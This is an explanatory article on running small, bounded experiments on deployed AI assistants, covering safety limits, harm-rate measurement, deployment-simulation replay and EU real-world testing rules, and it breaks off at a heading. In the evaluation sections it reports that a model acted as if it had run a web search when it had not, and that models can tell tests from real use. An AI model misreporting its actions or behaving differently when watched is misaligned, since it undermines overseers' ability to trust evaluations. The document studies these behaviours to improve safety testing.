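# Safe exploration and bounded probing of deployed AI systems

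## What it means to probe a running system within limits

Bounded probing means making small, deliberate changes to an AI system while people are using it and measuring the effects, while keeping every change within a safety limit the operator set beforehand. For example, a company that runs a chat assistant might make it less cautious about medical questions for a few thousand users, then count how many questions it resolves and how many dangerous replies it gives. In the 1950s, the statistician George Box proposed tuning factories this way without interrupting production, a method he called evolutionary operation.

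A *live system* is an AI system that real users or processes depend on while someone tests or tunes it. Its *baseline* is the setting currently in use. The operator knows how the system behaves at the baseline and can return to it (a *rollback*). A *probe* is a small, deliberate change the operator makes to the live system to learn how it responds.

Careful operators first test a copy of the system in a laboratory, on stored or invented inputs, where no user can be harmed. These offline tests leave a good deal unknown, which is a reason to also experiment, within limits, on the system people are relying on.

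### What offline tests leave out

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of its programming assistant, Claude Code, from high to medium, so that the model would think for less time before replying. In internal tests, the medium setting had been slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, as it recounts in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Nothing in that account suggests that the tests measured intelligence or speed wrongly, but they could not measure how users would weigh one against the other.

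A second change that spring is less clear-cut. To make the assistant less wordy, Anthropic's engineers added a line to its standing instructions that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after release. A better offline suite would have caught the drop, but the engineers ran the broader tests only because they were investigating user complaints.

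Users also change what they ask once they have seen what a system can do, and a fixed list of test questions cannot reflect that. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, describes a hypothetical case of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model's drafts are far more often excellent, and it succeeds on 70% of difficult requests against the older model's 30%. Each model starts with 100 users making routine requests. Users who receive an excellent draft return with a harder request, those who receive an adequate one return with another routine request, and those who receive a useless one leave. In the second round, the newer model faces 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the older model faces 10 difficult and 80 routine. The newer model's success rate falls to 72.2% and the older one's to 83.3%, so over both rounds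 the older model looks better by about five percentage points. The live comparison captures the shift in requests that the offline one missed, but an operator who looked only at the total would keep the worse model.

Commercial chatbots store memories of their users, which can change their answers, but test suites mostly query a model without any. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste fixed questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers without user history and in 35% of answers inside real accounts. The study used only 13 questions, including four benchmark questions chosen because their answers already varied offline, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap usually is.

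*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such gaps lead to wrong decisions by comparing an offline score with the results of randomized experiments on a deployed assistant at Meta. The raw score came from a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. In 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, it pointed in the opposite direction from the live result. A calibrated version made no such errors on the same comparisons. Offline prediction can therefore work, but calibrating the score meant mapping it onto live results, which had to be collected first. The outcome was engagement, however, and the study does not show that the same method would predict harmful replies.

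Harmful behaviour is also hard to test for because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and genuine use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The researchers instead took real past conversations and had the new model write the next reply, which brought the share labelled as tests close to that of real use. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured, with some much larger errors. For example, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 and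 later measured 35.2.

They also point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. A live probe on a few thousand users covers far fewer conversations than that simulation, so it can't be relied on to find rare disasters.

A setting that stays within its limit in spring can drift past it by autumn even if nobody changes it, and only measurement in use will show this. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained language models on real user requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on requests from another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with otherwise identical models trained on matching requests. They were small models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large general assistant may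 well hold up better. But Williams's team found that in OpenAI's own large models, the rate of the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than it changed from that model to its successor. Some of that variation may come from updates to the models' standing instructions.

### A running example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant has one adjustable setting, from 0 to 1, that governs how readily it answers doubtful requests, such as questions about drug doses or picking locks. It refuses almost all of them near 0 and answers almost all of them near 1. The baseline setting is 0.50, where 0.5% of the assistant's replies are harmful. The operator has set a limit of 1.0% on harmful replies and assumes that the harmful rate rises by at most 4 percentage points per unit of the setting.

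The *objective* is the quantity the operator is trying to improve, here the share of legitimate but suspicious-looking requests that receive a useful answer. The *safety measure* is the quantity that must stay within a limit, here the percentage of harmful replies. The operator measures them separately because a single combined score could rise even as harmful replies increased, if the gain in useful answers outweighed them.

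The figure of 4 points per unit is a *slope bound*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. It gives the operator a way to reason about settings that nobody has tried. Write h(x) for the percentage of harmful replies at setting x. For any x above the baseline, the assumption then reads

h(x) ≤ 0.5 + 4 × (x − 0.50).

At 0.55 the ceiling is 0.5 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.7%. The true rate there may be lower, perhaps no higher than at the baseline, and the operator will find out by probing. The *safe set* consists of the settings whose ceiling is at most 1.0%, which the operator believes, on stated assumptions, to be within the limit. That belief is only as reliable as the slope bound. If the harmful rate is nearly flat up to 0.54 and then jumps above the limit, the formula will wrongly classify 0.55 as safe.

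### Three quantities that go by the name of "step size"

When people who tune live systems talk about "small steps", they can mean any of three numbers. *Probe size* is how far a probe departs from the baseline. *Update step* is how far the operator moves the baseline after seeing the probe's results. *Exposure* is the share of users or traffic that receives the changed system. Suppose the baseline setting is 0.50. The operator serves 0.55 to 2% of traffic for a week, likes the result, and then moves everyone to 0.52. The probe size was 0.05, the exposure 2% and the update step 0.02.

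Each of these three numbers controls a different harm. Probe size limits how bad the system can become for a person in the test group, where the slope bound keeps the harmful rate at or below 0.7%. Exposure sets how many people are in that group. At 2% of traffic, the changed setting produces 20,000 replies a day, of which at most 140 are harmful, compared with 100 at the baseline. The update step can add the most harm because it affects all traffic. At a setting of 0.52, the harmful rate is at most 0.58% across all million daily replies, which allows up to 800 extra harmful replies a day, compared with 40 from the probe.

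Confusing these numbers can hide a violation. An operator might serve 0.90 to one user in a thousand and describe it as a tiny step. Under the slope bound, the harmful rate in that group could reach 2.1%, more than twice the limit. The average over all traffic would rise from 0.5% to at most about 0.502%, a change too small to notice on a chart of total traffic. For this reason, the limit in the example applies to every group that receives a setting, however small.

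Exposure can also be too low. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), engineers at LinkedIn, write in *SQR* that teams waste time and resources when they widen a change too slowly and make worse decisions when they widen it too fast. Exposure can also change without the operator intending it. In August 2025 a fault sent about 0.8% of the requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routine load-balancing change then raised that share to 16% at the worst hour. The fault was no more severe for the people it affected, but it affected twenty times as large a share of requests.

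The size of a probe is easy to measure when it changes a numeric setting, but much harder when it rewords an instruction or swaps in a new model. Anthropic's length cap was two short sentences, a very small edit to the text, yet it lowered a quality score. A probe therefore has to keep the change in behaviour small, and a small edit does not guarantee that.

### Safe exploration as the 2016 paper posed it

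A more general form of this problem arises in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and adjusts to get more of it. The program's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, usually with some randomness. Every such program faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploring, which means trying one that looks worse or unfamiliar because it may learn something. The operator of the assistant faces the same choice between serving 0.50 to everybody, which exploits, and trying 0.55 on some users, which explores.

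*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. The problem is to ensure that exploratory actions do not lead to "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods of the time, such as occasionally choosing a random action, made no attempt to avoid danger. A designer can forbid particular catastrophes by hand, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected this approach to fail once systems acted in settings too varied for anyone to list every catastrophe in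 advance.

Their wording weighs harm against the value of learning, so it allows some harm if the lesson is worth it. Later authors have often been stricter. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy used during learning, not only the final one, to satisfy the safety constraints. Bounded probing adopts this requirement.

Unlike the 2016 problem, bounded probing starts from a baseline that already works and stays near it. The assistant's operator never has to find out what happens at 0.95, whereas a learning robot may start with no acceptable way to mop.

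The two are still closely related. Amodei and colleagues suggested building a baseline policy from expert demonstrations and limiting how far exploration may stray from it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that moves part of the way from a policy known to be safe towards one optimized for performance. It also notes a drawback of caution, since the safe policy may be far from the best. If the assistant would be most useful at 0.95, an operator who stays near 0.50 will not find that out.

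*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the fundamental obstacle in this field as how to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Probing only near the baseline does not remove this obstacle, because the operator must still assume that the baseline is acceptable, that the slope bound holds nearby, and that rollback works. Rollback also restores only the setting. Returning it to 0.50 within minutes does not help a user who has already acted on a harmful answer about a drug dose.

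## Setting the limits and testing offline first

While every user still receives the baseline, the operator can set the rules for the test and learn what it can from stored conversations. It is best to set the rules at this stage, because loosening a limit is tempting once early results look promising.

### Decisions to make before the test

The operator first writes down what the test may change, which in the running example is the assistant's one adjustable setting. Everything else that could affect the harmful rate must stay fixed: the model, its standing instructions, the filters around it and the *grader*, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. If another team edits the standing instructions during the test, nobody can tell which change moved the harmful rate. Updating the grader can also move the rate, even when the replies stay the same.

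The operator also has to work out who bears the risk. A user who asks about a drug dose bears the risk of a bad answer, but if the question is about picking locks, the risk falls on the lock's owner, who is not in the test group and does not know about the test. Risk can also be uneven within the group. The rate might be 0.7% overall but much higher among children or people in a mental-health crisis. The operator can set a separate limit for such users or leave them out. Leaving them out protects them, but the test then yields no evidence about them, so good results from other people do not justify giving them the new setting afterwards.

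The faster a team can roll back a change, the less damage a wrong assumption can do. Suppose the slope bound is wrong and the harmful rate at 0.55 is 5%. At 2% of traffic, the test group receives about 830 replies an hour, of which about 42 would be harmful instead of the usual 4. If the team needs six hours to notice, decide and switch back, the group will receive about 250 harmful replies, compared with 25 at the baseline rate. If everyone were on 0.55, users would receive 12,500 harmful replies in the same six hours. The switch may take minutes, but noticing and deciding can take far longer. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its change to Claude Code's reasoning effort. Rehearsing a rollback with the people who will be on duty gives a more accurate estimate of the total time than the engineering documents do.

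Finally, someone whose success does not depend on the objective needs the power to stop the test without asking permission. A program can do part of this job by rolling back automatically when the number of harmful replies passes a limit the operator set in advance. But a program counts only what its designers thought to measure, so people with vaguer doubts also need a way to act on them. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that it had released despite some testers' misgivings.

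### Five forms of safety limit

In the example, a violation occurs when the true harmful rate in any group exceeds 1.0%. A single harmful reply is not a violation, since 0.5% of replies are harmful even at the baseline. "Staying within the limit" can still mean several things. The table applies five of these meanings to a test group that receives 20,000 of the assistant's million daily replies, and shows the highest setting each one permits if the slope bound holds.

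| Form of limit | Rule in the example | Highest setting for the test group |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any step | No group's harmful rate may ever exceed 1.0% | 0.625 |
| High probability of no violation | The chance that any group's rate exceeds 1.0% at any time in the test must be at most 5% | about 0.61 |
| Violation rate on average | The harmful rate across all traffic may not exceed 1.0% | 1.00 |
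| Total harm budget | The test may cause at most 1,000 extra harmful replies | 1.00, for two and a half days |
| Never worse than the baseline by more than a set fraction | No group's rate may exceed the baseline rate by more than 20% | 0.525 |

Bounded probing requires that no step violate the limit. The operator finds the edge by setting the ceiling equal to the limit: 0.5 + 4 × (x − 0.50) = 1.0, which gives x = 0.625. This calculation treats the baseline rate and the slope bound as known. In practice the operator has only estimates of both, so nobody can unconditionally promise that there will be no violations.

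A *high-probability* limit makes part of this uncertainty explicit. The operator declares a risk tolerance, here 5%, and leaves a margin for measurement error. If the baseline rate is 0.5% give or take 0.05 percentage points, the cautious starting point is 0.55%, and the highest setting falls to 0.6125. The margin does not protect against a wrong slope bound. The 5% also needs to cover the whole test, because 20 decisions, each with an independent 5% chance of a violation, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Allowing each decision a 0.25% chance keeps the total at or below 5%.

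A limit on the *average* is much looser. With 98% of replies at the baseline, the rate across all traffic would stay below 1.0% even if a quarter of the test group's replies were harmful. The slope bound keeps every setting far below that, so an average limit would allow all of them. Some operators average over probes instead and accept that, for example, one probe in twenty may break the limit, but this doesn't restrict how far that probe may exceed it. Averages make sense for small, repairable harms such as slow replies. Reinforcement learning researchers use them in constrained Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step decisions with a limit on the expected total of some unwanted quantity.

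A *total harm budget* caps the extra harm a test causes from start to finish. A probe at 0.55 adds at most 40 harmful replies a day, so a budget of 1,000 lasts at least 25 days. A probe at 0.60 adds up to 80 a day and may use up the budget in half the time. Of the five forms, only this one limits how long a test can run. On its own, though, it would also permit a setting of 1.00 for two and a half days, during which up to 2.5% of that group's replies would be harmful.

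The *relative* limit is the tightest in the table, but it can drift. If the operator adopts 0.525, where the harmful rate may be 0.6%, and measures the next 20% from there, the permitted rate grows to 0.72%, then 0.86%, then 1.04%, passing the original limit in four update steps. The fraction should always refer to the original baseline. Relative limits are more natural for the objective, which has no obvious absolute floor. If 60% of legitimate but suspicious-looking requests receive a useful answer at the baseline, a 5% margin means that at least 57% must receive one in the test group. Some versions apply the margin to the running total, so that gains from good probes can offset losses from a bad one, although the users who received the bad probe may see none of those gains.

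For this assistant, a reasonable choice is to hold every group under 1.0% with high probability and to add a harm budget. Without the budget, the operator could leave 2% of traffic at 0.625 for a year and add as many as 36,500 harmful replies without violating the 1.0% limit.

### What it costs to measure a harmful rate

All of these limits depend on a measured rate, and rare events are expensive to measure. If the true rate is p and the operator grades n independent conversations, the measured rate has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). A margin of two standard errors on either side captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a margin of m, the operator needs

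n = 4p(1 − p)/m².

Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points takes 4 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0005² = 79,600, or about 80,000 conversations. About 400 of those would contain harmful replies. That count typically varies by about 20 by chance, so two standard errors are 40 replies, which is 0.05% of 80,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

The graded replies have to be independent, and replies within one conversation tend to go wrong together, so the operator should grade one reply from each conversation. If a conversation averages five replies, the test group's 20,000 daily replies come from 4,000 conversations, and collecting 80,000 conversations takes 20 days. At 0.55 the harmful rate may be as high as 0.7%, and the same margin then requires about 111,000 conversations, or 28 days. By then the probe could have caused about 1,100 extra harmful replies,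 more than the whole budget. A margin of 0.1 points takes only a week and is still narrow enough to tell 0.7% from the limit of 1.0%.

Rarer harms take far more conversations to measure. Estimating any low rate to within 10% of its value takes about 400 harmful replies. Williams and colleagues found content that OpenAI classes as extremist in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, so finding 400 cases would take nearly nine million conversations. If graders find no cases in n conversations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 80,000 conversations with no cases, a harm could still occur once in 27,000 replies, or 37 times a day in the assistant's traffic.

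Collecting more data does not correct the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 500, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to the measured rate, four times the margin achieved with 80,000 conversations. The operator can estimate this error by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions, including replies it passed as harmless.

### Replaying stored conversations

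Some of this measuring can happen without exposing any users to the new model. In Deployment Simulation, a method from Williams and colleagues, the new model continues real past conversations. OpenAI also describes the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The evaluator samples conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The evaluator then fixes the categories and grading instructions and counts the bad replies in each category. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast for its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders run on real traffic to measure the forecast's error.

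The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, both to replay and to measure how each released model behaved. They compared replay with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the live rate of some category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model replaced an old one. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the test recorded an unsafe rate of zero for both the old and the new model. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

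Replay got only one of the large changes wrong, and the error was serious. It predicted less sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, but the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

The forecasts predicted the direction of change better than its size. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7, and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. A much cruder method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator cannot know in advance which rates will change, so replay is still worth running.

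The researchers, all at OpenAI, registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before the release. They revised the forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. They later found and corrected two mistakes in their work that had made the method look better than it was. Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. The researchers isolated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

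Suppose the operator in the running example replays stored conversations at 0.55 and gets a harmful rate of 0.7%. A typical error of 1.5 times in either direction would put the live rate anywhere between 0.47% and 1.05%, so replay could miss a violation. The operator can run the same check by replaying at 0.50, where the live rate is known to be 0.5%. If replay gives 0.4% there, it is underestimating the rate, and a rough correction raises the forecast for 0.55 to about 0.88%. The operator can also replay at settings that no user should receive. A sudden jump in harmful replies at 0.80, for example, would be a reason to distrust the slope bound.

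Replay has a floor below which it cannot detect anything reliably. Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind of misbehaviour has to be before an audit of N conversations should find it. They assumed that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. They then allowed a total chance of 5% of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each, and looked for the lowest rate θ at which

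Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10.

For about 700,000 conversations, θ is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000, the rate at which the sample contains 20 cases on average. There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit. The only new misbehaviour in the period was GPT-5.1's use of its web browser as a calculator, which the audit did find in replayed conversations, but it was fairly common. For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI says the lowest rate it can measure is one in 200,000 messages. In a service with a million replies a day, a harm just below that rate would occur almost five times a day.

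The forecasts also depend on which conversations are replayed. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those. An operator without many stored conversations can start with public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data, and correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time.

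Replay also cannot show how users adapt to a new model, such as by returning with harder requests, as they do in Li's example of the email drafts, because each conversation ends with a message that someone wrote to the old model. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but simulated users may not change their habits as real ones do.

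### Replay when the system uses tools

Replay is much harder with an *agent*, an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending network requests. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at the time, which is often impractical to recreate. Letting an unreleased model call the real tools would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict, some of it irreversible.

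Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with a coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

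That is a large improvement, but the researchers used only sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code, and few operators will have that for their customers' systems. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, and testing may matter most in those sessions. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 against its own traffic, simulated misbehaviour rates matched real ones. This shows that the simulation is realistic for a model already in service, but forecasting how a new model will behave is harder.

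### Consent and the European rules

Replay uses people's past conversations without giving them worse replies, but a live probe gives some people replies that the operator has reason to think may be more harmful. One argument against asking for their consent first is that companies change their products all the time without asking, and the baseline was itself once an untested guess. Asking about every small change would also send users so many requests that they would soon accept them without reading. The argument for asking is that a probe is deliberate. The operator has calculated that the harmful rate at 0.55 may be as high as 0.7%, and the user has no way of knowing this. The case for consent is strongest where the possible harm is serious and a rollback would not undo it, as with questions about drug doses.

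European law requires consent for some kinds of test. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows companies to test *high-risk* AI systems on real people outside regulatory sandboxes, which are officially supervised trials. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses, and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, these tests are subject to special conditions because of their possible consequences for individuals.

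Article 61, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires people to consent freely before they take part in a test. The company must first tell them the test's nature and purpose, any inconvenience it may cause, and how they can ask for the system's outputs to be reversed or disregarded. It must also date and document their consent. Blue Note Logic's copy of the article includes the requirement to tell people how long their participation should last, and their right to refuse or withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. A test may run for six months, with one possible extension of six more, according to the compliance guide *Real-World Testing (Article 60)*.

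These testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but the postponement covers requirements in Chapter III of the Act, and the testing rules are in a different chapter. The same regulation widened Article 60 to include AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, now including machinery, under a plan agreed between the company and the authorities.

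The rules do not bind the operator in the running example, because Article 60 covers tests before a company puts a system on the market or into service, and the assistant is already in use. A general chat assistant is also not normally high-risk. The rules would matter to a company that has built a tool for ranking job applicants and wants to try it on real applicants before selling it. The company would need each applicant's consent and a way to set the tool's ranking aside if the applicant asked. Setting a ranking aside is practical if the company holds back rejection letters until the test is over.

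The operator of the assistant could still borrow from these rules by asking users once whether they are willing to take part in tests, telling them how long each test lasts, and sending a correction to anyone who received a harmful reply. These steps would not protect the owner of the lock, who never had a chance to refuse. Asking for consent would also change what the test measures, because volunteers may ask different questions from people who decline. The operator can check for this before the test starts by comparing the two groups' rates of harmful replies on the baseline.

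## Choosing the size of a test change

With the limits in place, the operator has to decide how far the first probe should depart from 0.50. A larger departure makes the effect easier to distinguish from random variation between users, but it is also more likely to harm the people who receive the probe.

Suppose the grader scores each answer to a legitimate but suspicious-looking request from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful). The average score at the baseline is 0.60, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. Near the baseline, the average rises by about 0.011 for every 0.01 added to the setting. If the operator compares 1,000 answers at a new setting with 1,000 at the baseline, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.018. At a setting of 0.51, the expected rise of 0.011 is smaller than that error. At a setting of 0.60, the rise is about 0.10, more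 than five times the error, but the harmful rate may be as high as 0.9%.

### Evolutionary operation

Chemical manufacturers had the same problem in the 1950s. Engineers found good temperatures and pressures in small laboratory equipment, but the best settings for the full-sized plant were often different, and large changes there could produce unsellable batches. Box (1957) argued in *Evolutionary Operation* that a factory should produce information about how to improve its product along with the product itself. There were too few technical specialists to do this, so he designed a method that plant workers could run during normal production. They would make changes too small to spoil the product and repeat them until they could distinguish the effect from random variation.

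Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, describes the procedure for a process with two adjustable factors, such as temperature and pressure:

1. Take the current settings as the centre and choose a slightly higher and a slightly lower value for each factor.
2. Run the process at the four corners, which are the combinations of high and low values, and usually at the centre too. These five runs make up a *cycle*.
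3. Calculate each factor's effect, which is the average result at its high value minus the average at its low value, and compare it with the chance error.
4. If no effect stands out, run another cycle at the same settings and average the results.
5. Once an effect stands out, move the centre to the best corner, or further in the same direction, and start again. The cycles run around one centre make up a *phase*.

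If many cycles reveal no effect, the team can space the settings more widely, swap one factor for another, or stop. Box left these decisions to a committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician. He set no fixed number of cycles, and Rutten found that the people running each published application chose their own number. In the trade-magazine tutorial *EVOPeration*, Roesler (2007) gives the number as five.

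In *Evolutionary Computation and Experimental Design*, Pryde (2001) works through an example adapted from a 1960 paper by Barnett. The figures are the yields of a chemical process.

| Run | Temperature | Pressure | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre | centre | 9.38 | 7.92 | 9.34 | 8.88 |
| 2 | low | low | 6.66 | 8.40 | 8.53 | 7.86 |
| 3 | high | high | 11.04 | 8.83 | 10.66 | 10.18 |
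| 4 | high | low | 9.04 | 8.25 | 8.52 | 8.60 |
| 5 | low | high | 9.48 | 9.96 | 9.53 | 9.66 |

In the first cycle, run 3 beat run 2 by 4.38, but in the second it won by only 0.43. To estimate the noise, the workers subtract the earlier average at each setting from the new reading, take the spread between the largest and smallest differences, and multiply it by a constant from a printed table. After two cycles this gives a standard deviation of about 1.19 and a 95% error limit of ±2.32. The effect of pressure was 1.74 and that of temperature 0.67, so neither stood out. After three cycles the pressure effect was 1.69, almost unchanged, but the error limit had shrunk to ±1.07. The phase could then end with a move to higher pressure. (Pryde's tables label this effect as temperature, but the positions the thesis gives for the five runs make it pressure.)

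About half of the narrowing came from the extra cycle and the other half from a lower noise estimate, which was based on very little data. The effect would still have narrowly passed with the earlier noise estimate. More generally, the workers test for an effect after every cycle and stop as soon as they find one, which raises the false alarm rate above the nominal 5%.

Box's plant workers can run the plant at only one temperature at a time, so a change in raw materials between runs can look like an effect of temperature. The assistant's operator can avoid this problem by serving 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on the same day to randomly chosen users.

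According to Pryde, manufacturers rarely used the method, partly because of the repetitive paperwork and partly because managers would not risk substandard output from a process that already worked. Rutten adds that supervisors usually insist on the smallest change they can measure, which requires an impractical number of cycles. Halving the spacing between the settings halves the effect, so the team needs four times as many cycles to detect it.

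A later variant, rotating square, deals with this by turning the pattern 45 degrees and widening it by a factor of √2 after each cycle until an effect appears. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, knew of nobody who had applied it. In a live system, the widening would need a cap. If the assistant's operator started with a probe size of 0.03, four widenings would take it to 0.12 and a fifth to 0.17, which would put the upper setting at 0.67, beyond the safe edge of 0.625.

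Lowe reported that only one variant, simplex, had seen much use. With two factors, it starts from three settings, drops the worst and tries a new one on the opposite side, so it moves after every reading. In Rutten's simulations, simplex was better with little noise, and Box's approach was better with substantial noise or more than three factors. Scores for chat replies are very noisy, which favours Box's approach.

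### The best probe size for measuring a slope

With a single setting, the operator can dispense with Box's corners and measure a slope, which is how fast the objective changes as the setting changes. Let f(x) be the average usefulness score at setting x. One group receives x + a and another receives x − a, where a is the probe size. The operator scores n answers in each group and calculates the averages Y₊ and Y₋. The estimated slope is

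g = (Y₊ − Y₋) / 2a.

If a single score has standard deviation σ, each average has variance σ²/n, and the difference between them has variance 2σ²/n. Dividing by 2a divides the variance by 4a², so the variance of the slope is

σ² / (2na²).

Doubling the probe size cuts this variance to a quarter. The disadvantage is that f is usually a curve, and a straight line between two distant points on a curve can have a different slope from the curve at the midpoint. A Taylor expansion, which writes the curve near x in powers of a, gives

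f(x ± a) = f(x) ± a f′(x) + a² f″(x)/2 ± a³ f‴/6,

where f′, f″ and f‴ are the first, second and third derivatives, with f‴ taken somewhere between x and the probe. Subtracting the lower value from the upper one removes f(x) and the term in f″. If the third derivative never exceeds M in size, the error left after dividing by 2a is at most Ma²/6. This error is called *bias*, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

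Noise therefore falls as a grows, and bias rises. The usual measure of total error adds the variance to the square of the bias:

σ²/(2na²) + M²a⁴/36.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a⁶ = 9σ²/(nM²), so the best probe size is

a = (3σ / (M√n))^(1/3).

For σ = 0.4, M = 12 and n = 10,000, this is (1.2/1,200)^(1/3) = 0.1. The standard error of the slope is 0.4/(0.1 × √20,000), or about 0.028, and the bias is at most 0.02. An M of 12 fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve on which usefulness rises from 0.13 at a setting of 0 to 0.94 at 1, passing through 0.60 at the baseline. The true slope at the baseline is 1.10, and without noise the two probes would estimate it as 1.08.

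The table shows how other probe sizes would perform with the same 10,000 scores on each side. The last column assumes the operator also checks 10,000 conversations on each side for harmful replies.

| Probe size | Standard error of usefulness slope | Largest bias | Ceiling on harmful rate at the upper probe | Standard error of harmful-rate slope (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.283 | 0.0002 | 0.54% | 5.0 |
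| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.080 | 1.3% | 0.25 |

An operator who only wants to know whether usefulness rises or falls with the setting does not need the best probe size. The slope of usefulness is about 19 times its standard error with a probe of 0.05, and nearly four times with a probe of 0.01. But at 0.01, the slope of the harmful rate has a standard error of 5 points per unit, and the slope itself may be as high as 4. The operator would see a clear benefit and no clear sign of harm, even if the harmful rate were rising that fast. The harmful rate should therefore determine the smallest useful probe.

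The operator can estimate σ from ordinary traffic but has to guess M, which depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured. Because the formula takes a cube root, a guess of M that is eight times too high only halves the probe size. A guess that is too low can do more damage. If M were really 96, the bias at a probe size of 0.1 could be as large as 0.16. The operator can check for this by measuring the slope with probe sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, since a difference much larger than the standard errors suggests a strongly curved objective. Traffic affects the best probe size even less than M does, since a service would need 64 times as many scores to halve that size.

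### When the safety limit is tighter

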